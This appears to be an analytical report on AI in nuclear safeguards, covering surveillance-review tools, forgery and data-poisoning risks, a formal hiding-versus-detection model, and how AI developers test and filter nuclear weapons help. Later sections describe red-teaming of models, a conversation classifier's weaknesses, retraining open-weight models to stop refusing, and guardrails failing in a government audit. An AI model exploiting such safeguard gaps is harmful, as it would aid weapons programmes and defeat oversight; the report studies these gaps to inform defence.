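Video review is the most advanced of these uses. Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues note in *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity* that reviewing footage takes a lot of time and concentration. Most footage shows nothing happening, or people doing routine jobs unrelated to nuclear material.

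The European Union's Joint Research Centre has built a tool for sorting safeguards surveillance images, called Next Generation Model Trainer. Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance*, explain that no ready-made model recognises the relevant objects, which differ from plant to plant, so the team trains a separate model for each camera and each area of interest. A large vision model, already trained on other pictures, extracts the features of each image, and a small classifier uses them to sort the images into relevant and irrelevant. To save labour, the software selects the images whose labels would be most useful for training, has an inspector label them, and copies those labels to similar images.

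In one six-month period, the tool cut the number of events inspectors had to review from 700 to 11, according to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026). Euratom inspectors, who check nuclear material alongside the IAEA, are now introducing the tool at plants across the EU. IAEA staff co-wrote the technical paper.

This saves a lot of labour, but the saving does not show how well the tool would catch a diversion. The Joint Research Centre says the tool still spots everything that matters, but its announcement gives no rate of missed events, which would be hard to establish from so few cases. Even if all 11 events were relevant and the tool found every relevant event in the period, its true miss rate could be as high as 24 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate was below 1 per cent would take about 300 relevant events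 without a miss, or almost 14 years at 11 every six months. Testers can speed this up by staging events or combining results from many plants, but combined results are less informative when every camera has its own model.

Another approach needs less training for each camera. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from a US national laboratory that lets a reviewer search surveillance images by typing a description. The team tried it during a training exercise, processing the images overnight and showing participants the results on the last day. The participants liked the text search, but that is not evidence that it is accurate.

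### Satellite images and open-source text

Parada and colleagues' Oak Ridge assessment reports that the IAEA acquired 556 satellite images in 2017 and 1,768 in 2023. In 2025 the agency acquired more than 2,800. Change-detection software compares two images of a site and marks differences, such as a new building or road. Images can also show vapour from cooling towers or discharges into nearby water, which help analysts estimate how much nuclear material a plant is using or producing. The workshop report urges the agency to test models for analysing satellite images on safeguards problems first, since a program that does well on ordinary scenes may do badly on nuclear sites.

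In 2018 the IAEA finished a €41 million overhaul of its safeguards computing, called MOSAIC. It said the new software had raised the number of open-source items it collected from tens of thousands a year to 140 million (IAEA, 2018), which is too many for staff to read. A filter that wrongly passed 0.1 per cent of them would still send analysts about 380 irrelevant items a day. Discarding the one paper that matters would be a worse error, because nobody may ever find out.

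Parada and colleagues describe an IAEA prototype that ranked new documents by relevance and sorted them by the stage of nuclear fuel production they concerned. They also suggest *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a program finds passages in the agency's own library and gives them to a language model to use in its answer. An analyst can then check the answer against those passages. The method reduces the risk that the model invents something, but the program can still miss the right passage, and the model can still misread the passages it receives. The workshop report recommends considering smaller, more transparent programs for sorting text.

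### Too few examples of diversion

A model that looks for diversion would ideally learn from many recorded diversions. Inspectors have hardly any, because few secret programmes are known, and those few differ widely. Developers can instead train software on normal activity so that it flags departures, or they can create artificial examples of diversion.

*Summary of the Working Group on AI for Safeguards Verification* (Sokolov, 2021) describes the second approach for spent fuel. Computer simulations supplied both the training data and the test data. The software was sometimes as accurate as traditional instruments, but this was not enough for it to work on its own. A good score on such a test may mainly show that the software has learned the simulation. Sandia National Laboratories in the United States combined real and synthetic images of uranium containers in a dataset called Limbo, which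 at least lets researchers check whether a model trained on synthetic images also works on real ones.

Satellite researchers have the same shortage. *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery With Deep-Learning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) describes an attempt to adapt image generators to nuclear power plants. After removing blurred and poor-quality pictures, the researchers had 202 images of 185 plants, which they used alongside a general collection of 2,100 land-use images. With little more than one picture per plant, a model can learn what nuclear plants look like but almost nothing about how a site changes, which an analyst needs to know to spot secret construction. The nuclear images also covered only power stations, and a hidden enrichment plant may look more like a warehouse.

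Artificial images are still useful for training people. *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery* (2024) describes making them for a tabletop verification exercise, where the organisers know the right answer because they built the scene.

The rarity of diversion also makes false alarms a problem, as it does in screening export licences. With the error rates assumed there (90 per cent of real cases caught, 1 per cent of innocent ones flagged), 100,000 camera events a year would produce about 1,000 false alarms. If inspectors acted only when an equally accurate radiation monitor also raised an alarm, and the two instruments made independent errors, false alarms would fall to about ten, but the chance of catching a diversion would fall from 90 to 81 per cent. Inspectors can avoid some of that loss by briefly checking every alarm and visiting the site only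 when both instruments raise one.

### Forgeries, corrupted data and false leads

States altered images of sensitive sites long before AI could do it. Parada and colleagues mention a Swedish agency that hid a government headquarters in aerial photographs by editing trees and fields over it. They warn that a state could now use AI to forge satellite images, to conceal its own work or to incriminate another country.

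AI makes documents easier to fake. The forged papers about Iraq and Niger that the IAEA exposed in 2003 contained crude mistakes. One letter carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office more than ten years before its date. A forger using a language model with access to public records would probably avoid that kind of error, so inspectors have lost one of the simplest ways to catch a forgery. The IAEA will have to rely more on checking where a document came from and whether physical evidence supports it.

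Someone who can alter a plant's sensor readings, or the examples an AI model learns from, may cause the model to treat something abnormal as normal. This danger is not new, because plant operators already supply much of the data used in safeguards. But a person who compares readings by hand may notice something odd that a model has learned to ignore.

False reports can waste analysts' time even if they convince no one. Suppose someone plants 10,000 of them online and a filter rejects 99 per cent. The other 100 reach analysts, and if each takes half a day to check, that uses 50 working days. The false reports could also help a guilty state dismiss a true one as fake. The IAEA's *Symposium on International Safeguards 2026 / Scientific Programme* (2026) included AI among technologies that could undermine safeguards. It also listed oversight of the agency's own AI tools as a topic for the meeting.

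The existing defences vary in how far they depend on trusting computers.

| Defence | What it shows | Reliance on digital trust |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated camera | The picture came from that camera and nobody has altered it since | Heavy: the camera's software and secret keys must be intact |
| Electronic seal | When someone opened a container | Heavy for the log, light for visible damage |
| Metal seal with unique markings | Whether someone opened a container | Almost none |
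| Sample that an inspector takes | What the material is | Light: laboratories use computers, but several can analyse the same sample |
| Inspector's visit | What is in the building that day | None |
| Plant's own sensor data | How the operator reports that the process is running | Heavy, and the operator controls the sensors |

An authenticated camera attaches a code to each picture, calculated from the picture and a secret key, so that any later change can be detected. This protects strongly against image generators, because even a perfect fake would lack the right code. It protects less well against someone who breaks into the camera or steals the key, which AI could make easier. In its 2026 plan, the IAEA asks for help detecting breaches of unattended equipment quickly, particularly those that new technology makes possible.

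Commercial satellite images lack a chain of custody from the inspectors' own instruments. But the agency chooses and buys many of them itself, and it can compare images from different companies, dates and types of sensor, so a forger would have to make them all consistent. It would probably be easier to plant a false document with a foreign intelligence service, which would then pass it on in good faith.

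Samples and visits are the best defence against AI deception because a forger would have to change physical material rather than data. A state can block both by refusing access, as Iran has done at its bombed plants. The agency then depends on the images and reports that are easiest to fake.

### Money and secrecy

The IAEA can adopt new AI models less freely than a state that wants to produce forgeries, which can use whichever model it likes. The agency's analysts keep their most sensitive information on a secure network with no outside connection, so they cannot send it to a commercial model over the internet. They can run smaller or open-weight models on their own machines, but these lag behind the best ones. This limitation matters little for video review, where a small classifier works well, but more for analysing documents in many languages, where the newest models have a clearer advantage.

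The IAEA is also short of money. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* gives a regular budget of €442.1 million for all its work, including nuclear safety and development projects. The regular budget pays for inspections, but improvements such as AI tools depend heavily on voluntary contributions. The agency is exploring a fund that could accept money, services and equipment from private companies. AI developers are obvious potential donors, but a state under investigation would ask who built the software that flagged it.

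### Could an AI finding persuade the Board?

The IAEA's Board consists of governments, and an accused state will argue back. On 31 May 2025 Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, dismissed the agency's latest report as based on fabricated data from Israel, according to Iran International's *Iran says IAEA report is political, based on 'fabricated data' from Israel* (2025). He did so even though inspectors had taken their own samples at one of the disputed sites. If the main evidence had been a model's score that nobody could explain, Iran could have rejected it more easily and the agency would have struggled to defend it.

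AI is already part of that argument. Asked in October 2025 about Mosaic, software from the US company Palantir, Grossi denied that the agency blindly followed an AI platform's conclusions. Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), a machine-written summary of the meeting, quotes him as saying that inspectors draw the conclusions and AI only helps to filter and order information. The agency has its own MOSAIC, a computing overhaul it finished in 2018, and the shared name has probably added to the confusion. At a press conference that month, Grossi rejected an Iranian journalist's suggestion that an IAEA report had led to war (UNifeed's *UN / IAEA GROSSI PRESSER*, 2025).

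Alvira (2026), in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, argues that safeguards could be a less political starting point for NPT members to cooperate on AI than nuclear command and control. That comparison is probably right, but the dispute over Iran suggests that even technical uses of AI become political once they affect a particular state.

A finding's persuasiveness depends mostly on whether people can check it without trusting the model. If software marks a new building on a satellite image, analysts and the Board can look at the image and see the building themselves. The model's inner workings hardly matter, because it was only used to decide where to look. If software estimates an 87 per cent chance that a country is running a secret programme, diplomats have nothing to examine. They might also suspect bias, with some reason, since a model trained on a few past offenders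 may flag states that resemble them and overlook a state that cheats in a new way.

The same distinction applies under the Additional Protocol, where inspectors need a reason to ask to visit an undeclared place. An unexplained alarm would be a poor reason, but the image or trade record behind it might be enough. If the state admits inspectors, their samples can replace the software's finding as evidence. An opaque model is least useful when the state refuses, because the agency must then argue from the original lead.

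## What does a formal model say about AI, hiding and detection?

AI helps both the states that hide nuclear work and the agencies that look for it, so a lot depends on which side improves faster. In a September 2025 article in *Risk Analysis*, Allison and Herzog model this competition by estimating how many secret weapons programmes would go undetected over ten years. Their model covers only states. In an interactive version, *The Technological Arms Race for Nuclear (In)visibility* (2025), they call the model "a conceptual framework, not a forecast".

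### Two scores and the gap between them

The model gives each side a score. P(t) stands for how well technology helps a state hide a weapons programme in year t, and D(t) for how well inspectors and intelligence agencies can detect one. Neither score has a unit. The difference between them is the *Relative Advantage Index* (RAI):

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

A negative value means detection is ahead. Allison and Herzog start P at 20 and D at 50, with 2025 as year zero, so the index begins at −30. They chose these values to reflect a consensus that detection has a meaningful lead today.

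P follows a logistic curve, which rises quickly at first and then flattens out towards a ceiling. With the ceiling at 120, the equation is:

P(t) = 120 ÷ (1 + 5e^(−gt))

The growth rate g differs between three scenarios. In "Limited AI" it is 0.23 a year, a doubling every three years, which is roughly the pace at which 3D printing spread. In "Disruptive AI" it is 0.33, a doubling every 25 months, which is about the time between the releases of OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3. In "Transformative AI" it is 1.19, a doubling every seven months, which some AI capabilities have recently matched. The ceiling slows P from the start, so even its first doubling takes somewhat longer than these doubling times.

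D rises in steps, because governments have tended to improve detection only after a crisis, as they did after discovering Iraq's programme in 1991. In the ordinary case, D rises by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. Allison and Herzog also model a "moonshot", a large detection programme that might include heat-sensing satellites and AI-assisted monitoring. It adds 12 points to D in year 1, 10 in year 3 and 10 in year 6.

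Another equation turns the gap into a chance of detection:

Probability of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

The probability is close to 100 per cent when detection is far ahead and 55 per cent when the scores are equal. It never falls below 10 per cent, because monitoring always has some chance of uncovering something. Under the large programme, the 0.4 becomes 0.6, so the probability changes more sharply with the gap between the scores.

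The last input is how often states start secret programmes. Allison and Herzog assume that each of about ten technically advanced states has a 0.5 per cent chance of starting one each year, which gives 0.05 attempts a year, or one every 20 years. They multiply the rate of attempts by the chance of missing one and add up the results over the decade to get the expected number of undetected attempts, R(10). If attempts occur independently, the probability of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−R(10)).

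### Working through the slowest scenario

In the Limited AI scenario, D is 55 between years 3 and 7. P reaches 55 after about 6.3 years, when 1 + 5e^(−0.23t) equals 120 ÷ 55. The next detection upgrade raises D to 59 in year 7, but P has reached 60 by then, so hiding stays ahead of detection for the rest of the decade.

The detection equation is very steep, so detection catches 98 per cent of attempts when it is ten points ahead of hiding but only 12 per cent when it is ten points behind. Nearly all the risk therefore comes from the years in which hiding is ahead, and each of those years adds about 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 undetected attempts. Hiding is ahead for 3.7 years in this scenario, which gives a total of 0.17 undetected attempts, the same as the published figure.

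The next table compares the three scenarios. The overtaking times follow from the equations, and the expected numbers come from Allison and Herzog.

| Scenario | Hiding overtakes detection, ordinary upgrades | Hiding overtakes detection, large programme | Undetected attempts in ten years, ordinary upgrades | Undetected attempts in ten years, large programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 6.3 years | 10.3 years | 0.17 (16% chance of at least one) | 0.003 (0.3%) |
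| Disruptive AI | 4.4 years | 7.2 years | 0.26 (23%) | 0.13 (12%) |
| Transformative AI | 1.1 years | 1.4 years | 0.40 (33%) | 0.39 (32%) |

The large programme delays the point at which hiding overtakes detection by four years in the slowest scenario, but by only about four months in the fastest. The near-zero risk in the first row also depends on stopping the count after ten years. Allison and Herzog write that hiding never overtakes detection in that case, but by their own equation it does so shortly after the decade ends. Over 15 years with no further upgrades, the expected number would be about 0.2 with the programme and 0.4 without it.

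### When hiding looks easy

More states might try if they thought they would get away with it. Allison and Herzog allow for this by letting the rate of attempts rise with the gap, up to four times its starting value:

Attempts per year = 0.05 × [1 + 3 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.1 × (RAI − 40)))]

The estimates assume two or three states that have so far held back. In the slowest scenario, the expected number of undetected attempts hardly changes, because hiding never gets far enough ahead of detection. In the middle scenario, it rises from 0.26 to 0.36, which means a 30 per cent chance of at least one undetected attempt, and the large programme still reduces it to 0.13. In the fastest, it rises from 0.40 to 1.44, a 76 per cent chance of at least one, and the large programme reduces it only to 0.90, or 59 per cent.

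Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection could contain the risk if hiding improves at a moderate pace. If hiding improves very fast, they think governments would gain more by restricting the enabling technology (for example, through export controls or limits on the release of AI models) or by giving states fewer reasons to want a weapon.

The opportunism boost has the largest effect in the model and the least evidence behind it. Allison and Herzog acknowledge that they based its settings on plausibility rather than precedent. States might also misjudge the gap, since governments can't directly observe one another's detection abilities. A state that overestimated those abilities would hold back even when hiding was easy.

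### Errors in the article

The article prints the detection equation twice, with opposite signs. Equation 5, used above, has the right sign. Equation 2 and an appendix have the wrong one, which makes detection more likely as hiding improves, the reverse of what Allison and Herzog intend. With the wrong sign, the starting gap of −30 gives almost no chance of detection.

The error appears to affect the printed text and not the simulations. Using equation 5 to recalculate the six cases without opportunism gives results within 0.01 of the published ones. The opportunism results are harder to reproduce. With ordinary upgrades and the stated settings, the middle scenario comes to about 0.42 instead of the published 0.36, and the fastest to about 1.34 instead of 1.44. A threshold roughly twice as sharp as the stated one would account for both differences. The article also says that the rate of attempts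 doubles when hiding is about 45 points ahead, but under the equation it doubles at 33. None of these discrepancies changes the order of the scenarios.

Allison and Herzog make another claim that matters more for policy, that raising the detection floor from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the fastest scenario. But without opportunism, hiding is far ahead of detection for most of that decade, so the chance of missing an attempt would fall from about 90 to 85 per cent, a reduction in risk of only 6 per cent. Elsewhere they say, correctly, that lowering the floor from 25 to 5 per cent would raise the risk by about a quarter. They nevertheless rank the floor among the two strongest levers. Two other settings, one of which is the ceiling on P, shift the result by about 40 per cent, yet they describe these as secondary.

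### How good is detection today?

At the starting gap of −30, equation 5 gives a detection probability of 99.9994 per cent, or one missed attempt in about 180,000. Allison and Herzog say they set the steepness of the curve to match the IAEA's target of roughly 90 per cent, but the equation gives 90 per cent only when detection leads by about five points. The target is also poorly suited to the model, because the agency uses it to plan checks on declared material and has no comparable figure for finding secret plants. Near-perfect detection is also hard to reconcile with how long Iran's centrifuge work and Syria's reactor stayed hidden.

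Suppose instead that the curve is flatter, giving 90 per cent at the starting gap, and that the large programme still makes it 50 per cent steeper. In the slowest scenario, the expected number of undetected attempts would be 0.18 with ordinary upgrades and 0.05 with the programme. The programme would still be valuable, but it would remove about 70 per cent of the risk instead of the published 98 per cent.

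The assumed rate of attempts is also uncertain. As a cross-check, Allison and Herzog count four secret programmes uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Excluding the two that began before 1991 gives a rate of about 0.06 a year, close to their assumption. But if an equal number stayed hidden, the true rate and every expected number in the model would be about twice as high.

### The ceiling decides the result

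Allison and Herzog accept that physical limits would constrain even a state with superhuman design help. Their model represents these limits only by a ceiling on P, which they call a stylised proxy. They set the ceiling at 120, about twice the highest level detection reaches with ordinary upgrades and well above the 82 it reaches with the large programme. These assumptions guarantee that hiding eventually overtakes detection in every scenario, and that faster AI progress only makes this happen sooner.

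The robustness checks cover only ceilings from 100 to 140, so they do not test this assumption. The table below shows the fastest scenario recalculated with lower ceilings, ordinary detection upgrades and no opportunism.

| Ceiling on P | Expected undetected attempts in ten years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.40 | 33% |
| 70 | 0.38 | 32% |
| 55 | 0.13 | 12% |
| 45 | 0.006 | 0.6% |

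Lowering the ceiling on hiding from 120 to 70 makes almost no difference to the risk, because hiding still ends up ahead of detection. Below about 60 the risk falls steeply, and at 45 it almost disappears, even though AI improves just as fast. The most important question is therefore whether physical constraints keep hiding below the level of detection. Running the model cannot settle this, because the ceiling is an input that the modeller chooses.

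The model sets the same ceiling for a state that starts from ore and one that already holds uranium enriched to 60 per cent, but the right ceiling probably differs between them. It is plausibly low for the first state, which has every stage of production to hide, and much higher for the second.

The model also leaves out how long a programme takes. Each attempt faces a single chance of detection, set by the gap in the year it begins, whereas real programmes last for years and can be exposed in any of them. If the 10 per cent floor applied separately to each year of a five-year programme, the chance of discovery would be 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 per cent. Better sensors might also later catch a state that began while hiding was easy. But AI could shorten the programme, leaving fewer years in which to find it. An undetected attempt also does not always produce a weapon, since badly run programmes can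 fail without outside interference.

### Can anyone tell which scenario is under way?

The three growth rates come from the spread of other technologies and from the pace of AI. Doubling an AI model's capability does not make a secret enrichment plant twice as easy to hide. Allison and Herzog connect AI capability to hiding a plant mainly by claiming that AI will replace tacit knowledge. That claim is weaker for physical work than for design and software.

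Since the article appeared, AI has advanced faster than the slowest scenario, "Limited AI", allows. In that scenario, models level off at about the ability of a capable graduate student, and the mathematics models did in 2026 is well beyond that. But P could still follow the slow path if the physical parts of a programme remain as hard to hide as before.

In the fastest scenario, hiding overtakes detection after 1.1 years, which would be around 2026. Nobody can check whether this has happened, because neither score corresponds to anything people measure. Researchers could measure some of the factors behind the scores, such as how much AI speeds up the development of industrial machinery, or how often analysts miss a simulated secret plant with and without AI tools. The results would still need to be converted into scores, but they would at least rule out some scenarios.

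The Society for Risk Analysis gave the article one of its Best Paper awards for 2025 (Herzog, 2025, *CNS AI and Nuclear Proliferation Research Wins Best Paper 2025 Award*). The award recognises influence on the field, so it is not much evidence that the article's numbers are right. There appears to be no published critique of the model.

### Early investment and the limits of detection

The case for investing early in detection holds even though the model's inputs are doubtful. An upgrade to detection helps most if it arrives before hiding has caught up. After that, it has to be large enough to put detection ahead again. In the middle scenario, starting the large programme three years later would raise the expected number of undetected attempts from 0.13 to about 0.21, losing about two-thirds of the programme's benefit. Whatever the exact scores, delay would have the same effect in any race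 where one side improves steadily and the other in occasional steps.

Allison and Herzog also say that when hiding improves quickly, bringing an upgrade forward by two years reduces risk more than doubling its size. In the fastest scenario this is true of the first ordinary upgrade, but the gain is tiny. Having it in year 1 instead of year 3 lowers the expected number by about 0.006, while doubling its size in year 3 achieves nothing. In the middle scenario the first upgrade already arrives in time, so doubling its size helps but moving it forward does not. Governments have good reason to start soon, because they do not know which scenario they are in and new sensors take years to build and approve.

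To speed this up, Allison and Herzog propose a Frontier Detection Acceleration Initiative, in which governments, inspectors and technology companies would fund prizes and grants, build prototype sensors and look for new routes to a weapon before a state uses them. They say this investment would cost little compared with the losses it would prevent. The model doesn't include costs or losses, so it cannot support that comparison.

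The other main conclusion, that detection alone may not be enough if hiding improves very fast, holds only if the physical ceiling is high. In that case, slowing improvements in hiding would help a great deal. With opportunism included, moving from the fastest scenario to the middle one reduces the expected number from 1.44 to 0.36 without the large programme, and from 0.90 to 0.13 with it. But the rate of improvement is an input to the model, so these figures measure the benefit of slowing it and don't show that anyone could do so. Restrictions on AI models would be especially hard to enforce once people can download capable versions.

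Governments could also try to lower the ceiling, an option that Allison and Herzog do not examine. Reducing stocks of enriched uranium, or limiting how many countries hold fuel enriched to nearly 20 per cent, would leave a state with more work to hide. Under the model's equations, a low enough ceiling reduces the risk more than the large detection programme does in the fastest scenario.

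## What do AI developers test and block, and is it needed?

Allison and Herzog favour limits on the release of AI models if methods of hiding nuclear work improve very fast. Developers can also impose some limits themselves. They can test how much a model would help a weapons project, train it to refuse such help, monitor conversations for misuse and keep dangerous text out of its training data. Developers have done some of this for nuclear weapons, but their recent published work on dangerous abilities mostly concerns biology, chemistry and hacking.

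### Testing what a model knows

Some of the most detailed public results are two years old and come from OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), which covers o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI gave o1 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering, mostly on topics relevant to proliferation, and it outperformed the older GPT-4o by 20 per cent. On another 87 questions, which called for expert or tacit knowledge, o1 scored 70 per cent. Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote both sets.

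Nine specialists also tried to get help with nuclear and radiological weapons from a version of o1 that had not been trained to refuse. (A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.) They rated 32 of their 42 conversations low risk and the other 10 medium. Four conversations were at first rated high risk, but further reviewers lowered those ratings.

OpenAI concluded that the version with safeguards could not meaningfully help anyone develop such weapons. It said its assessment was limited because it had used no classified information, and that a comprehensive evaluation would need the US Department of Energy. With 87 questions, the score of 70 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. OpenAI compared o1 with human experts on several biology tests but published no such comparison for the nuclear ones, so it is unclear whether a specialist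 would score higher or lower. Multiple-choice questions are a weak test of tacit knowledge, because someone who recognises the right answer may still be unable to make a machine work. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the published data did not reflect the model OpenAI released, and that the tests drew out the model's abilities poorly.

The Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, can test models against secret information. It has worked with the AI company Anthropic since April 2024, and its staff have *red-teamed* successive versions of Anthropic's model Claude, playing an adversary trying to get dangerous help. They did this in a top-secret cloud system, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan*. Anthropic describes a year of this work but gives no scores and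 does not disclose whether Claude ever produced anything the NNSA considered dangerous. The secrecy is reasonable, because a list of questions that a model answered correctly could help a weapons programme, but it means that outsiders must trust the judgement of Anthropic and the NNSA.

Developers published less about nuclear tests in 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) has a section on radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, including detailed tests on chemical and biological weapons, but it has no nuclear section, and neither does OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Secret testing may have continued, but this became less certain for Anthropic after a political dispute. In February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology after a dispute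 over AI safeguards, according to PBS NewsHour's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). The Energy Department then began reviewing all its contracts with the company and uses of its technology, as Salem reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*.

The newer voluntary framework that the White House finalised in August 2026 is instead for testing models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

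### A filter for nuclear conversations

After the red-teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, written at a level of secrecy that allowed the company to use it. Anthropic turned the list into a *classifier*, a program that labels text as a spam filter labels email. The classifier can't tell a spy from a scientist if they ask the same questions, because it labels only the text. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes it more loosely, as telling a scientist who asks about reactors from a spy who wants weapons secrets.

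The NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts. It caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct.

These three figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. If *h* is the harmful share, the overall accuracy is 0.948*h* + (1 − *h*), which equals 0.962 when *h* is about 0.73. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts. If there were exactly 300, about 219 were harmful and 81 harmless, and the classifier missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

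Eighty-one harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless conversations would have a 44 per cent chance of flagging none of the 81. At the 95 per cent confidence level, the actual rate of false alarms could be as high as about 4 per cent.

That matters because harmful conversations, like illicit export orders, are very rare. Suppose users hold a million conversations about nuclear subjects and 100 of them are harmful. The classifier would catch about 95 of the harmful ones. The table shows how many harmless conversations it would also flag at four false-positive rates, all consistent with the test.

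| True false-positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 40,000 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |

In the top row of the table, reviewers would have to read more than 400 flagged conversations to find one that mattered, compared with about two in the bottom row. Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1 per cent would take a test of about 3,000 harmless prompts with none flagged.

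The invented rate of one harmful conversation in 10,000 may be too high. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy in about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns. Harassment is presumably far more common than attempts to build a nuclear weapon. OpenAI cautioned that its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour.

The classifier produced false alarms when Anthropic ran it on part of Claude's traffic as an experiment. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged people who were only discussing those events. A second program, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classed them as harmless. This arrangement is sensible because the first program can be oversensitive if the second is good at dismissing false alarms. But the second program could also dismiss a real case, and Anthropic has published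 no figure for how often that happens.

The evidence that the classifier catches real misuse is weaker. Anthropic reports that it flagged prompts from the company's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running, but this was an easy test because their prompts were deliberately alarming. Anthropic also refined the classifier over several rounds of feedback from the NNSA, and does not say whether it calculated the final scores on prompts kept out of that process. If it did not, the 94.8 per cent figure probably overstates how well the classifier performs.

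Much of the help that a weapons programme could use has no obvious link to nuclear weapons. Control software, fault diagnosis for high-speed machinery and letters to suppliers all have innocent uses, so a classifier that looks for discussion of weapons development would be unlikely to flag them. OpenAI runs systems that look for unsafe patterns across many conversations. These might help, but OpenAI designed the safeguards for GPT-5.6 around biology and hacking.

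Training a model to refuse does not close the gap either. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, found that guardrails on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok did not stop its investigators from developing detailed plans for terrorist attacks, according to *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026).

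### Nuclear risk in company policies and the law

The leading developers publish policies that list the most serious dangers they test for and set thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Nuclear weapons used to be more prominent in these policies. When OpenAI released o1, it formally graded the model's risk for nuclear and radiological weapons as "low".

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ended that practice. It sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches the "high" threshold in one of these areas, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. The framework moved nuclear and radiological risk to a list of research topics without thresholds. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about nuclear weapons and tests whether they do.

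OpenAI gave two reasons for the change. The first was that the necessary knowledge is largely secret, so "nuclear weapons development cannot be fully studied outside a classified context". This limits what a company can measure, and OpenAI's rules set thresholds only for dangers that can be measured. The secrecy is a good argument for involving the government, but it doesn't show how large the danger is. The second reason was the physical chokepoint, which OpenAI described as "significant physical barriers to success, like access to fissile material".

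Anthropic later made a similar change. When it introduced stronger safeguards in May 2025, it explained that a model reached one threshold in its policy if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In March 2025 it had added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two weapons thresholds, which cover only chemical and biological weapons. It gives no reason for leaving out nuclear weapons. It lists "weapons development" as an example under a threshold for AI that automates research, but for now Anthropic measures only research on AI itself.

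AI's help probably matters most when an industrial state decides to build a nuclear weapon. Of these rules, the older threshold for state programmes came closest to covering that case. The 2026 threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons considers well-funded teams, but it has no nuclear equivalent.

The law is broader than the companies' voluntary policies. California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both treat chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk as a single category that developers must address. Anthropic's compliance framework for the California law therefore covers nuclear threats, although its voluntary policy has no threshold for them. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's voluntary framework also used one threshold for all four kinds of weapon.

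A company can include nuclear weapons in a risk category without doing much about them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote in 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, defines the category to include help with designing, developing and acquiring nuclear weapons or materials. But the upper two of its three capability tiers mention only biological and chemical threats, so a model that became very useful to a nuclear programme would not move up a tier. OpenAI gives nearly the same two reasons for this as in 2025, and promises to keep researching nuclear risks and consulting national security officials.

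### Open-weight models and training data

A classifier works only where the developer runs the model. Users of an open-weight model can leave the classifier out and retrain the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that it stops refusing. OpenAI's framework treats the release of a model's weights as a reason to test it again, and asks testers to consider retraining it as an attacker might. But the framework requires this testing only in areas where it sets thresholds, which do not include nuclear risks.

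One advantage of open weights for governments is that the NNSA can download a model, even a Chinese one, and test it in secret without the developer's cooperation. But if the agency found something alarming, nobody could withdraw the copies already in circulation.

Removing dangerous text before training is the main protection that still works after a model is released, because users cannot easily restore what the model never learned. OpenAI says it filters training data to reduce risks and uses safety classifiers to limit harmful content, but the published description for GPT-5.6 does not mention nuclear material. A program like the Anthropic classifier could in principle sort training documents as well as conversations. False alarms would matter much less in that use, since wrongly discarding 4 per cent of harmless documents about nuclear subjects would leave the model knowing less about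 reactors but would not cause any user to be wrongly flagged. Misses would matter more, because documents on the same subject repeat one another, so the model might learn enough even if only 5 per cent of the dangerous ones got through.

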